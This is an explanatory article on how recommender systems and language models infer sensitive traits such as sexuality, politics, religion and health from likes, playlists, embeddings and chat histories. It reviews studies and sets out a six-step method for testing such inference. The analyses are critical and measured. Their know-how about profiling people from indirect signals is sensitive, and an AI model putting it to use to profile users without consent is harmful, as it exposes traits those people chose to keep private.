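# How personalised systems infer sensitive attributes of their users

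## What it means to infer a sensitive attribute

Many online services use what they have recorded about a user to decide what to show them. A streaming service picks films for a viewer's home page, and an AI assistant shapes its answers around earlier conversations. These records can also reveal things the user never disclosed, such as an illness or a religion. Suppose a woman asks an assistant for low-sugar dinner ideas, asks again the next week, and then asks which fruits raise blood glucose least. The assistant starts treating her as diabetic, leaving desserts out of its meal plans and adding notes about carbohydrates. She may be diabetic, but she never said so, and she may instead be cooking for her father.

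That case is invented, but researchers worry about very similar ones. In Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), the privacy researcher Jennifer King describes a hypothetical user who asks a chatbot for low-sugar or heart-friendly recipes. The chatbot classes the user as "health-vulnerable", and the user then sees adverts for medication. King thinks the information could easily reach an insurer.

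*Personalisation* means adapting recommendations, answers or adverts to one user, based on records of what that user does or says. Each recorded act (a like, rating, play, purchase, search or prompt) is a *behavioural signal*. A *recommender* uses these signals to predict which items a user will choose and ranks them accordingly. Many recommenders represent a user's tastes as a list of numbers called a *user embedding*. Assistants work mostly with text, and some also keep a *memory*, a store of facts about the user that they reuse in later conversations.

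A *sensitive attribute* is a trait people commonly keep private, mainly health, sexuality, political opinion or religion. European law has its own list, called "special category data", and its own tests for what belongs on it. *Attribute inference* means using indirect signals to predict a trait the user has not stated.

### Stated, recalled, stored or inferred

An assistant's answer can reflect a user's diabetes for different reasons. She may have typed "I have type 2 diabetes" a few lines earlier. The model may be reproducing the fact from its training data, such as a blog she once wrote under her own name. The assistant may be retrieving a memory it saved months ago, when she mentioned her diabetes. The assistant has inferred her diabetes only if she has told nobody about it and the assistant has worked it out from recipes and questions about fruit.

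People confuse inference with memorisation partly because "memory" has two meanings. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, use the word only for stored context about a user, and not for information that training leaves in a model's weights. Privacy research has focused heavily on the weights. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, sorted 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from the past decade and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or with cryptographic protection against direct leaks of chats. The remaining 8% covered attribute inference and two other problems. Removing names from a training set does not stop a system from inferring a sensitive attribute from a user's recipes.

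Monteiro and colleagues distinguish memory from inference by splitting the process into two steps. The system first extracts explicit facts, which commercial products call memories, from the user's messages. It then derives conclusions from those facts. In their example, Alice asks for help with an email to her manager requesting sick leave. The extracted fact is that Alice wants a sick-leave email. A model can combine this with general knowledge about how workplaces run to infer things about her role at work, her relationship with her manager, and her health. In a fuller version, the user mentions waking with a fever again and promises to send some client work that evening. The system infers that she may have an ongoing health problem and, with 78% confidence, that she may feel pressure to work while ill.

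Errors can enter at either step. Monteiro and colleagues ran a system of this kind on the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users, who then rated 215 of its conclusions. The system made an extraction error when it mistook a detail in a job description one participant had pasted in for a fact about that participant. It made a reasoning error when it generalised another participant's one-off request into a habit. Users rated 77.2% of the conclusions accurate. The rated conclusions were not a random sample, since users picked about half because they stood out and the system picked the rest for their sensitivity. People are also imperfect judges of claims about their own character.

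Earlier privacy studies often use "inference" both for spotting what a user has stated and for drawing a conclusion that goes beyond it. These studies can count it as an inference when a model only spots the words "as a nurse" in someone's post, so their success rates are not directly comparable with rates for conclusions alone.

The distinction also matters when users try to delete information about themselves. A user can delete a stored fact ("prefers low-sugar recipes") and see that it is gone, but a system can repeat an inference if the messages behind it remain. If the system stores its inferences alongside facts, the entry "has diabetes" looks the same whether the user said it or a model guessed it.

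### How weak signals add up

Systems can infer a sensitive trait because some signals are more common among people with the trait than among people without it. A single signal, such as a recipe request, doesn't prove that a user has the trait, but Bayes' rule gives a way to combine several signals into an estimate of how likely it is.

Suppose 10% of a service's users have some trait. This share is the *base rate*. A certain show attracts 30% of the users with the trait and 5% of the rest. For a user who has watched it,

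$$P(\text{trait}\mid\text{watched})=\frac{0.10\times 0.30}{0.10\times 0.30+0.90\times 0.05}=\frac{0.030}{0.075}=0.40$$

so one viewing has raised the probability from 10% to 40%. The same sum is quicker in odds. Before the viewing the odds are 1 to 9. The show is six times as common among people with the trait, so the odds become 6 to 9, which is 40%. Now add a podcast that 30% of people with the trait play and 10% of the rest. That is three times as common, so the odds go from 6 to 9 to 18 to 9, or 67%. In a population of 10,000 the counts look like this:

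| Users | With the trait | Without it | Share with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Watched the show | 300 | 450 | 40% |
| Watched the show and played the podcast | 90 | 45 | 67% |

If a system flags everyone in the bottom row as having the trait, its *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged people who have the trait, is 67%. A third of the flagged people don't have it, and the system misses 910 of the 1,000 people who do.

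Positive predictive value depends heavily on the base rate. If 1% of users had the trait instead of 10%, and the show's appeal to each group stayed the same, 30 viewers would have the trait and 495 would not. The positive predictive value of the show alone would fall from 40% to under 6%. Many health conditions affect 1% of people or fewer.

The step to 67% assumed that the two signals are independent among people with the trait and also among people without it, meaning that within each group, watching the show makes playing the podcast neither more nor less likely. Suppose instead that the podcast is a companion to the show and every viewer plays it. The overall rates of playing the podcast can still be 30% and 10% (some people without the trait play it and never watch the show), but all 300 viewers with the trait and all 450 without it now have both signals. The probability stays at 40%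 because the podcast adds no information about viewers, yet multiplying the ratios would still give 67%.

Real logs contain many such near-copies, and the error compounds. Five more signals, each wrongly treated as tripling the odds, would raise a probability of 40% to over 99%. Dependence can also make two signals stronger evidence together than multiplying their ratios would indicate. If nobody without the trait does both things, anyone who does both must have it, even if each signal alone is weak. Multiplying ratios can't account for these dependencies, but a classifier fitted to people whose trait is known can learn them from the data.

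### Why predicting tastes brings traits along

In the worked example, somebody already knew who had the trait. The makers of a recommender usually don't know which users have it and haven't asked, but their system can still come to encode the trait.

The usual method is *collaborative filtering*, which predicts one user's choices from patterns across many users and items. Training adjusts each user's embedding until it predicts that user's choices well. If people of a certain faith tend to choose differently from everyone else, placing their embeddings near one another improves the predictions, so training will tend to do this even though no column is labelled with the faith. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *LEGO* that this makes the trait hard to delete, because user embeddings can encode gender, race and age even when the training data never list them, so even retraining from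 scratch on edited records does not solve the problem.

Resheff, Elazar and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations*, turned this intuition into a theorem. Write $v$ for a user's actual choice, $\hat v$ for the system's prediction of it, and $d$ for a trait. $H[v\mid d]$ is the uncertainty about the choice that remains once one knows the trait, and $I$ is the information that one quantity carries about another, zero if it carries none. Then

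$$I(v;\hat v) > H[v\mid d]\;\Rightarrow\; I(\hat v;d)>0$$

Sufficiently accurate predictions must contain some information about the trait. If they contained none, the trait and the predictions would together explain more than all of the user's choice, which is impossible. With the items held fixed, the system computes its predictions from the user's embedding, so the embedding contains at least as much information about the trait as the predictions do.

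Resheff and colleagues conclude that any meaningful recommender leaks any user characteristic, which goes further than their proof does. The proof's condition is very demanding when a trait shapes taste only weakly. In the example above, knowing the trait removes only about a tenth of the uncertainty over who watches the show, so the theorem covers only a system whose predictions remove more than nine tenths of it. It is hard to imagine a real recommender predicting that well. Leakage is still likely for ordinary correlations, but one has to measure it.

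Researchers trained a standard recommender on MovieLens, a public set of about a million film ratings by 6,040 people, and then tried to predict users' gender and age from the user embeddings alone. Their classifier got gender right for 77.8% of users, compared with 71.7% for always guessing "male". For age in seven bands, it was right for 44.9%, compared with 34.7% for always guessing the largest band. The embeddings therefore contain a little information about both traits. Most people wouldn't call their gender or age a secret, but researchers test these traits because MovieLens records them.

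A model may reveal a sensitive attribute even when that attribute isn't correlated with what the model was trained to predict. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained a model to predict gender from photographs of faces, in a dataset where gender and race were almost unrelated. They could then predict race from the model's internal representation of a face 62% of the time, compared with 43% by guessing. The result barely changed when every face in training was of a single race. They call this *overlearning*, meaning that a model trained on a simple task learns general features that are also useful for other tasks. They tested images, text and medical records, so their results support the general idea more than any particular claim about film ratings.

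Embeddings can reveal private attributes, even though they are rows of numbers that no human can read. Beková and Alves (2026), in *Encoded but Exposed*, observe that companies frequently share user and item embeddings with outside service providers, and cite several studies in which recommender embeddings leaked such attributes. A recipient who knows a trait for some of the users can train a classifier on their embeddings and use it to infer the trait for everyone else.

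Raw accuracy is a poor measure of such a classifier. If 10% of people have a trait, a program that predicts "no" for everybody is right 90% of the time. Researchers therefore often report the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the probability that a classifier scores a random person with the trait above a random person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations* (Vassøy, Kille and Langseth, 2026) uses AUC to measure how much demographic information a recommender's user representations contain.

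AUC does not depend on the base rate. This makes it useful for comparing models but a bad guide to how likely a flagged person is to have the trait. In the worked example, using the show alone as a classifier gives an AUC of 0.625 (with ties counted as half) whether the trait affects 10% of users or 1%. The positive predictive value, however, is 40% in the first case and under 6% in the second.

A trait encoded in a user's representation does not necessarily shape what that user sees. Vassøy and colleagues compared recommenders and found that the amount of demographic information in the user representations was not a good proxy for how much recommendations differed between demographic groups.

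### The Target pregnancy story

Companies also infer sensitive attributes on purpose. The most famous example comes from *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (The New York Times, 2012). Andrew Pole, a statistician at the American retailer Target, wanted to find pregnant customers early, because new parents change their shopping habits. Women on Target's baby-shower registry had disclosed their due dates, so he could see what they bought before those dates, such as unscented lotion, mineral supplements and large bags of cotton balls. He used about 25 products to give every shopper a pregnancy score, and soon had a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant.

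A man walked into a Target near Minneapolis, furious that his daughter, who was still at school, had received coupons for cribs and baby clothes. A few days later he apologised to the manager, having learned that his daughter was pregnant and due in August.

The model is reasonably well documented. Pole described the project in a recorded conference talk in 2010 and discussed his work with the reporter, Charles Duhigg. The only source for the anecdote is an unnamed employee who took part in the conversation. Target told Duhigg that almost all of his statements contained inaccurate information, but declined to say which ones. Nothing in the article links the daughter's coupons to Pole's scores. Eric Siegel, who had invited Pole to give the talk, stressed this gap in an account reprinted in *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* (Piatetsky, 2014). Siegel founded the conference and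 makes his living from predictive analytics, so he is hardly neutral, but anyone can check his point against the article. A *Forbes* headline turned the implication into a statement that Target had known about the daughter's pregnancy before her father did. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the original article alongside a 2020 rebuttal.

Piatetsky adds that Target hid its baby adverts among unrelated ones, such as lawn mowers next to nappies, so a mailing based on the model should not have alarmed a father at all. But this may not have applied to the Minneapolis coupons, because Target began mixing the adverts only after some women had reacted badly to more obvious mailings, and Duhigg does not say whether the coupons came before or after that change. The statistician Kaiser Fung, whom Piatetsky quotes, gave a more mundane explanation for the lawn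 mowers, which is that Target knew many of the coupon books would go to women who were not pregnant. Fung's point is about positive predictive value, and Duhigg does not say how many of the women on Pole's list were pregnant.

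## Testing what likes, ratings and playlists reveal

When customers haven't disclosed a trait, outsiders can't check a company's guesses about it, such as Target's pregnancy scores. Researchers instead work with people who have disclosed the trait. They withhold it from a classifier, have the classifier guess it from behavioural signals, and count how often the guess is right. The method has changed little since 2013, and anyone can follow the same six steps to test what their own recommender could infer.

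1. Choose the attributes and the groups to compare. Researchers most often test age and gender, but the results may not carry over to religion or health. Separating Christians from Muslims is also a different task from separating Christians from everyone else.
2. Obtain labels, which are the true answers for each person, from people who have agreed to take part. A validated questionnaire usually gives better labels than a profile field.
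3. Build features by turning each person's signals into a row of numbers. Some signals nearly state the attribute, such as liking a page called "Being Gay", so it is worth running the test with and without them.
4. Train a classifier on some of the people.
5. Test it on the others. All of one person's data must stay on the same side of the split, because a classifier that has seen half of someone's playlists may recognise the person instead of the trait. In *cross-validation*, researchers divide people into, say, ten groups, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every group has had its turn.
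6. Compare the score with a simple baseline. The crudest baseline gives everybody the commonest answer. A better one uses whatever an attacker would know without the signals.

### The Facebook Likes study

Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel ran the best-known test of this kind in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013). Their 58,466 volunteers were American Facebook users who had installed an app called myPersonality, which Stillwell owned and earned revenue from. The volunteers supplied their profiles and their Likes, the clicks that show approval of a page, a band or a friend's post. The data covered 55,814 different Likes.

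The labels varied in quality. Politics and religion came from Facebook profiles, and drinking, smoking and drug use from online surveys. The researchers judged ethnicity from the profile pictures of 7,000 users. For sexual orientation, they used the profile field "Interested in" and labelled users gay if they were interested only in their own sex, which applied to 4.3% of men and 2.4% of women. Someone who hides their orientation would probably leave that field blank or fill it in falsely, so the study mostly tested people who were open about it. People with more to lose may also be more careful about what they like on Facebook, and the study doesn't show how well the method works on them.

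To build the features, Kosinski and his co-authors made a matrix with a row for each user and a column for each Like, with a 1 where the user had clicked and a 0 elsewhere. The roughly 10 million ones filled about 0.3% of the cells. They then compressed the matrix by *singular value decomposition*, which approximates a large matrix $M$ as a product of much smaller ones:

$$M\approx U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

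Each row of $U$ describes one user by 100 numbers instead of 55,814. Users with similar Likes get similar numbers, much as they would in a recommender's user embeddings. The compression uses no labels. For traits with two values, the researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which weights a user's numbers $C_1,\dots,C_k$ and turns the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{trait})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta_1C_1+\dots+\beta_kC_k)}}$$

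They kept 100 numbers ($k=100$) for most traits, but only 30 for sexual orientation, drug use and parental separation, which had fewer labelled users. They scored every model by ten-fold cross-validation.

The AUC was 0.88 for telling gay men from straight men and 0.75 for the same task among women. It was 0.85 for Democrats against Republicans and 0.82 for Christians against Muslims. Ethnicity (African American against white) and gender were easiest to predict, at 0.95 and 0.93. Drinking, smoking and drug use, the attributes in the study most closely related to health, fell between 0.65 and 0.73. Whether a user's parents had separated before the user turned 21 was hardest to predict, at 0.60.

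Under 5% of the gay users had liked explicitly gay groups or campaigns, so the model had to rely on weaker signals from more popular pages, such as those for Britney Spears or *Desperate Housewives*. Avoiding openly gay pages would therefore not have protected a user much.

Kosinski and colleagues also measured how accuracy grew with the number of Likes. They took 500 users with at least 300 Likes each (the median user had 68) and tested the model on random subsets of 1 to 300 Likes. Even one Like gave some accuracy, and each further Like added less than the one before. They published these results only for gender, age and the personality trait of openness, so the paper doesn't show how many Likes it takes to infer sexual orientation.

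### What an AUC of 0.88 means for one person

According to the study's abstract, the model correctly distinguishes between gay and straight men "in 88% of cases". Each case is a pair of one gay man and one straight man, so the figure is not the percentage of men the model classifies correctly.

Someone using the model for real has no pairs, only a list of men with scores, and has to pick a threshold above which to treat a man as gay. The published figures don't give the error rates at each threshold, but one can estimate them with an extra assumption. What follows is an illustration and not a result of the study. Assume that the scores of each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with the same spread but different averages. Measure scores in units of that spread, and call the distance between the averages $d$. The gap between a random gay man's score and a random straight man's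 score then has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt2$. The AUC is the chance that this gap is positive, so

$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad d=\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(0.88)\approx1.66$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$.

To catch 80% of gay men, the threshold has to sit 0.84 below their average, which is 0.82 above the average of the other men. About 21% of the other men score higher than that. With the study's base rate of 4.3%, a group of 10,000 men contains 430 gay men and 9,570 others, and the counts come out as follows:

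| Share of gay men caught | Gay men flagged | Others flagged | Flagged men who are gay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 344 | 1,972 | 15% |
| 50% | 215 | 462 | 32% |
| 10% | 43 | 16 | 73% |

The same model can therefore produce a long list that is mostly wrong or a short one that is mostly right. The 73% in the bottom row is the least reliable figure, because it depends on the extreme tail of the curve. If twice as many straight men scored that high, it would fall to 58%.

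Under the same assumption, a threshold that catches 80% of the target group gives very different results for the other traits. For gay women, with a lower AUC and a base rate of 2.4%, only about 4% of those flagged would be gay. For Muslims, who were 10% of the users labelled Christian or Muslim, the figure is about 21%. For Republicans it is about 62%, if they make up 35% of the users, which was the conservative share in the study. The AUC for party is slightly lower than for gay men, but the list of Republicans is much more reliable because they are a much larger share of users.

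In *I Can Tell Your Secrets*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a classifier with a high confidence threshold on internal data from Alipay, a Chinese payment app with more than 1.3 billion users. Alipay also hosts mini-apps, small programs for ordering food and other errands, and the classifier used records of which ones people opened and what they clicked inside them. After training on 200 users, it inferred private attributes with more than 95.5% accuracy, but only for the 16.1% of over 219,000 test users about whom it was most confident. That accuracy figure doesn't cover the other 84%. The result is still alarming at Alipay's size, since 16.1% of its users is more than 200 million people.

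Cai and colleagues considered an attacker who is an employee in advertising or lending. This employee can't open sensitive files but can see click histories, because the company doesn't class them as sensitive. The employee could take 200 labels from leaked databases instead of asking for consent.

### Playlists

More recently, Cecconello, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *From Beats to Breaches*, tried to infer personal attributes from Spotify users' public playlists. Their attack requires only a link to a user's profile, not inside access to Spotify. They collected more than 10,000 playlists from 739 people and described each playlist with 111 numbers, including measures of tempo, genre and artist popularity. They used five-fold cross-validation and never divided a user's playlists between the training and test sets.

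Some of the models classified one playlist at a time and averaged the results. Others analysed a user's whole collection of playlists. The most elaborate also linked playlists that shared a song, including those of different users, and performed best overall.

Their measure is the *macro F1 score*. For one category, F1 combines precision (another name for positive predictive value) and recall (the share of people in the category whom the classifier finds):

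$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Macro F1 is the average over all categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. These are some of the results:

| Attribute | Best of nine models | Random classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Drinks alcohol | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Smokes | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Sport | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Has a premium account | 0.56 | 0.20 |
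| Openness | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Extraversion | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Agreeableness | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Neuroticism | 0.44 | 0.12 |

The column for the random classifier makes the attack look stronger than it is. A classifier that ignores the playlists and assigns people to categories at random, in the right proportions, has a precision, recall and F1 of about $p$ for a category that contains a share $p$ of people. The shares add up to 1, so with $K$ categories its macro F1 is about $1/K$, and no other way of guessing blindly does better on average. The baseline should therefore be about 0.50 for two categories and 0.33 for three. A baseline of 0.04 for openness would be fair only if openness had 25 categories. With three levels (low, medium and high), the best model's 0.35 would be barely better than blind guessing.

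By this stricter standard, playlists do help predict smoking and drinking, since 0.61 and 0.59 are above 0.50, and any further categories would only lower the score to beat. For personality, if there were three levels, the improvement would be somewhere between tiny and modest. Reporting the best of nine models for each attribute also makes the results look a little better than they are, and 739 people is a small sample to divide into training and test groups.

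Cecconello and colleagues list sexual orientation, political preference and mental health among the things an attacker might want to know, but their data contain none of these. They tested whether playlists reveal a user's demographics, habits and personality. They also tested a defence that hides a user's real playlists among decoys.

### Recommendation lists and user embeddings

A person's recommendations can also reveal information about them. People post screenshots of these lists or leave them open on a shared television. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, tested how much an observer could learn from a list of 20 recommended items, depending on what else the observer had. In every case, the observer also knew the attribute being inferred for some other users and trained on their data.

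The following table gives their best accuracies on the MovieLens film ratings, for gender and for seven age bands.

| What the observer has | Gender | Age band |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always gives the commonest answer) | 71.7% | 34.7% |
| The recommendation lists | 71.0% | 35.0% |
| The lists and the recommender's own item embeddings | 73.8% | 37.3% |
| The lists and the items' titles | 73.9% | 41.2% |
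| The lists, the titles and other users' viewing histories | 76.4% | 46.5% |

Zhang and Liu compare their method with other classifiers, not with the top row. If their test users have the same mix as the full dataset, an observer with only the lists does no better than someone who never looks at them. The observer in the bottom row does better, but for gender avoids only about one in six of the mistakes that would come from always guessing "male". This observer is also unusually well informed, with viewing histories and gender or age labels for up to 90% of the users who supply them. The study covers only gender, age and occupation.

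Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Making Users Indistinguishable*, describe a procedure that a company could run on its own user embeddings. They trained two common kinds of recommender on two sets of film ratings and one of music listening. They then gave an attacker a random 10% of the user embeddings, along with those users' genders. The attacker trained a classifier on this sample, either a small neural network or the widely used program XGBoost, and guessed the gender of the remaining users. The researchers wanted to test whether they could remove gender from the embeddings after training, but they also ran the attack on the unaltered embeddings. On those, the AUC averaged over ten runs ranged from 0.62 to 0.75, depending on the dataset, the recommender and the classifier.

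Li and colleagues report an average accuracy of 68%. Their precision and recall figures are consistent with a test group of about as many women as men, where answering "male" for everyone would be right only half the time. The same answer would be right more than 68% of the time across all MovieLens users, but that is the wrong baseline because it doesn't come from the same test users as the score.

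The procedure works for any attribute, but it needs labels, and the public datasets supply only demographic ones. Li and colleagues tested only gender. *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems* (Roy, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also tested only gender, using film ratings. A company that wants to know whether its embeddings reveal religion would have to ask some of its users, with their consent, what their religion is and store the answers at least until the test ends.

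### Politics and health

A few researchers have gone beyond demographics. Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026), in *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, trained a recommender on the links that nearly 40,000 French Twitter users had shared. The recommender's task was to predict which websites each person would share from. Its only input was a matrix $R$ counting how often each user had linked to each of 426,014 web domains. Training approximates $R$ by a product of two smaller matrices,

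$$R\approx PQ^{\top}$$

where each row of $P$ is a user's embedding and each row of $Q$ is a website's. Nothing in the data said who was left-wing or which newspapers were conservative. The trained embeddings nonetheless arranged users from left to right, and age and gender did not account for the pattern.

This is good evidence that an ordinary recommender can pick up users' politics without anyone intending it. It is less clear how well this would work on an ordinary user, because everyone in the sample followed several politicians and so had an unusually strong interest in politics. Faverjon and colleagues also estimated each person's position from the accounts they followed, calibrated against expert ratings of the parties, rather than from views the person had stated. The test therefore shows only that the links people share agree with the accounts they follow. Positions estimated this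 way are probably close to people's actual politics, but they are a weaker measure than answers to a questionnaire.

Wang, Marchese and colleagues (2026) had much better labels for health in *Depressive symptoms are reflected differently across digital contexts*. They recorded the web and app use of 1,146 consenting German adults for six months, on phones, computers or both. Every month the participants filled in the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire that doctors use to measure the severity of depression.

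On phones, people with persistent moderate-to-severe symptoms did 15% of their activity between midnight and six in the morning, compared with 11% for people with minimal symptoms. They also spent about 22 minutes a day on entertainment, compared with 13. There were fewer differences on computers, and most ran the other way. People with more severe symptoms spent less time on news and shopping. A classifier trained on phone data could therefore be misleading when applied to laptop data.

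These links are real but weak. Behaviour, age, gender, income and sleeping habits together explained at most 10% of the variation in symptom scores. Wang and colleagues did not build a classifier, but the normal-curve assumption allows a rough estimate of how well one might perform. The largest difference between the two groups was in the length of phone sessions, at 0.37 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.60 for that signal alone. Combining signals would improve accuracy, but this comparison leaves out people with middling symptoms, who would be the hardest to classify. These results don't support the idea that a browsing log reveals depression as clearly as Likes revealed sexual orientation, though web categories are much coarser than 55,814 individual Likes.

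The evidence on religion and sexuality is older. Roy and colleagues cite earlier work that inferred political and religious views from search queries with up to 80% accuracy, but that figure means little without knowing what share of people held each view. None of the newer tests on playlists, recommendation lists or embeddings covers sexuality or religion, which leaves the 2013 results, from when Facebook Likes were public by default.

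### Are these attacks only guessing from population statistics?

Roy and colleagues also asked 630 people which film genres they associated with men and with women. Their classifier guessed gender better when it had two extra features, measuring how closely a user's films matched each stereotype, than when it used ratings alone. The survey recorded only common beliefs about men and women, and contained no information about the users whose gender the classifier guessed.

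One could object that all attribute inference works like this. Survey statisticians have filled in missing answers from known ones since the 1970s, a practice called *imputation*, and have rarely considered it an invasion of privacy. If a classifier guesses that a man is gay because he likes the same musicians as many gay men, it has applied a statistic about gay men to him, not uncovered his secret.

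Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, tested a version of this objection. They studied attacks on a model whose training data included the sensitive attribute. The attacker has a person's record with only that attribute missing. A typical attack runs the model on the record with each possible value filled in, then picks the value that makes the model most confident in the correct output. They compared such attacks with imputation, which infers the missing value from similar records without using the model.

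Several attacks were less accurate than imputation, and some were less accurate than guessing the most common value for everyone. On census data, guessing the most common race was right 78% of the time, while two of the attacks were right 6% of the time. The one attack that consistently beat this baseline used imputation itself, and was only slightly more accurate than imputation alone.

Access to the model helped the attacker much more when the attacker knew little about the population. Jayaraman and Evans used each method to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from Texas hospital records. With 5,000 similar records to learn from, imputation was right about 62% of the time, and an attack that could inspect the model's individual neurons about 64%. With only 50 records, imputation was right 24% of the time and the attack 50%, because the attacker could get population statistics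 from the model that 50 records could not supply.

The objection is right about how the inference works, but that doesn't make the inference harmless. Jayaraman and Evans draw on the computer scientist Graham Cormode's point that a population statistic is a privacy risk if it allows a more accurate guess about a particular person, whether or not that person's data went into it. Anyone with the model built from the Likes study's volunteers could have applied it to users who had refused to take part or had never heard of myPersonality.

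The objection does justify a better baseline than guessing the most common answer. A tester can train a second classifier on the same labelled people, using only what an attacker would know anyway, such as age, gender and home town, and score it on the same test users. The difference between the two classifiers' scores shows how much the behavioural signals add. The Likes article reports no such comparison, which could matter a good deal for some traits. For instance, users who liked Hello Kitty were more likely than average to be Democrats and also more likely to be African American. Likes predict ethnicity very well, so part of the 0.85 for party may reflect ethnicity, and an attacker who can already see a user's photograph would gain less from the Likes than that figure indicates.

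The right baseline also depends on who the attacker is. A streaming company's own analysts already have every user's ratings, so they may learn little more from the embeddings. But for an outside firm that receives only the embeddings, guessing the most common answer for every user is a fair baseline.

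## Testing what language models infer from conversations

The tests on likes, playlists and embeddings all required training a model on labelled people before it could infer anything about others. A large language model doesn't need this extra training because it has already learned from its training text how people of different ages, places and beliefs tend to write. Anyone can paste in a user's messages, ask how old the user is, and get an answer. An auditor can therefore skip two of the six steps for testing a recommender, building features and training a classifier, and needs labelled people only to check the answers.

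In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of what language models can infer about people from their writing. They sampled 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, on forums where people were likely to reveal something about themselves. They read the profiles and recorded what they could work out about eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They then gave the comments to nine models and asked for three ranked guesses at each attribute. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn" at a nasty junction, and GPT-4 places the commuter in Melbourne, where drivers make that turn.

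GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' label 85% of the time (*top-1 accuracy*), and one of its three guesses matched 95% of the time (*top-3 accuracy*). Using GPT-4 cost about a hundredth as much as using human readers. But the accuracy figures measure agreement with human readers, since no Reddit user confirmed a label. Staab and colleagues also counted only labels that the reader was at least "quite certain" of. This excluded everyone whose comments gave a human reader no evidence, so accuracy for an average Reddit user would be lower. The eight attributes did not include health, religion, politics or sexuality.

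*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that current models can name the reviewer behind about half of 15,000 anonymous conference reviews, each from a single text. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, was the best of the tested models at naming people. Recognising an author is different from inferring a trait, and it works best on people whose writing is in the model's training data. But an attacker who has a name can often look up the person's traits. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, and the studies of trait inference described below mostly used older or smaller models, so they probably understate what current models can do.

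### A thousand donated ChatGPT histories

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used labels from the users' own records, which Staab's team lacked. The researchers recruited 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan who donated their complete ChatGPT histories. A survey supplied each person's age and country, and the recruitment platform supplied their gender.

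Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weights model, first screened the users' messages and removed those in which people identified themselves, such as one beginning "As a single mother". The same model then read the remaining messages, wrote two or three sentences of reasoning, and predicted an age bracket, a gender and a country.

The study scores the answers by *weighted F1*, which is like macro F1 except that each category counts in proportion to the number of people in it. Men were 66% of the users, so a program that answers "male" for everyone has a precision of 0.66, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.79 for men. Its F1 for women is 0, so its weighted F1 is 0.66 × 0.79, or 0.52.

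The table compares the model's scores with those of this crude program and an XGBoost classifier trained on some of the users. The last two columns give plain accuracy.

| Attribute | Model, F1 | XGBoost, F1 | Commonest answer, F1 | Model, accuracy | Commonest answer, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 81% | 43% |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 76% | 66% |
| Age (four brackets) | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 52% | 40% |

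The accuracy columns are less dramatic. For gender, the model gains ten percentage points over always answering "male". For age it barely beats XGBoost.

Country is the strongest result, but the 0.86 may overstate how well the model infers it. Many Brazilians write in Portuguese, which reveals their country without any subtle inference. The XGBoost comparison is also weak. A program that recognised every Brazilian by language and guessed blindly among the other three countries, in the right proportions, would score about 0.51, almost as high as XGBoost. The article is also inconsistent about whether place names were removed. Its introduction describes a program that removed named entities, but its methods section describes using that program's output only for a separate count of disclosures. If place names stayed in, part of the 0.86 comes from reading them in the text rather than from inference.

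Of the Indian participants, 212 also donated their Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing histories. Zaman and Garimella ran the same model on each record separately, with these weighted F1 scores:

| Attribute | ChatGPT | Google searches | YouTube searches | YouTube viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Education | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
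| Vote in 2024 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Income | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

ChatGPT histories gave the best predictions of age, education and voting, and search histories gave the best predictions of the other attributes. Some of the differences are tiny. Only 38 of the 212 people were women, and Google's lead over ChatGPT on gender reflects about three more women correctly identified. Always answering "male" would score 0.74 in this group, so the 0.88 for gender is less impressive than it looks. The safest reading is that a chat history reveals about as much as a search history, which few people would consider anonymous.

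### The contents of a phone

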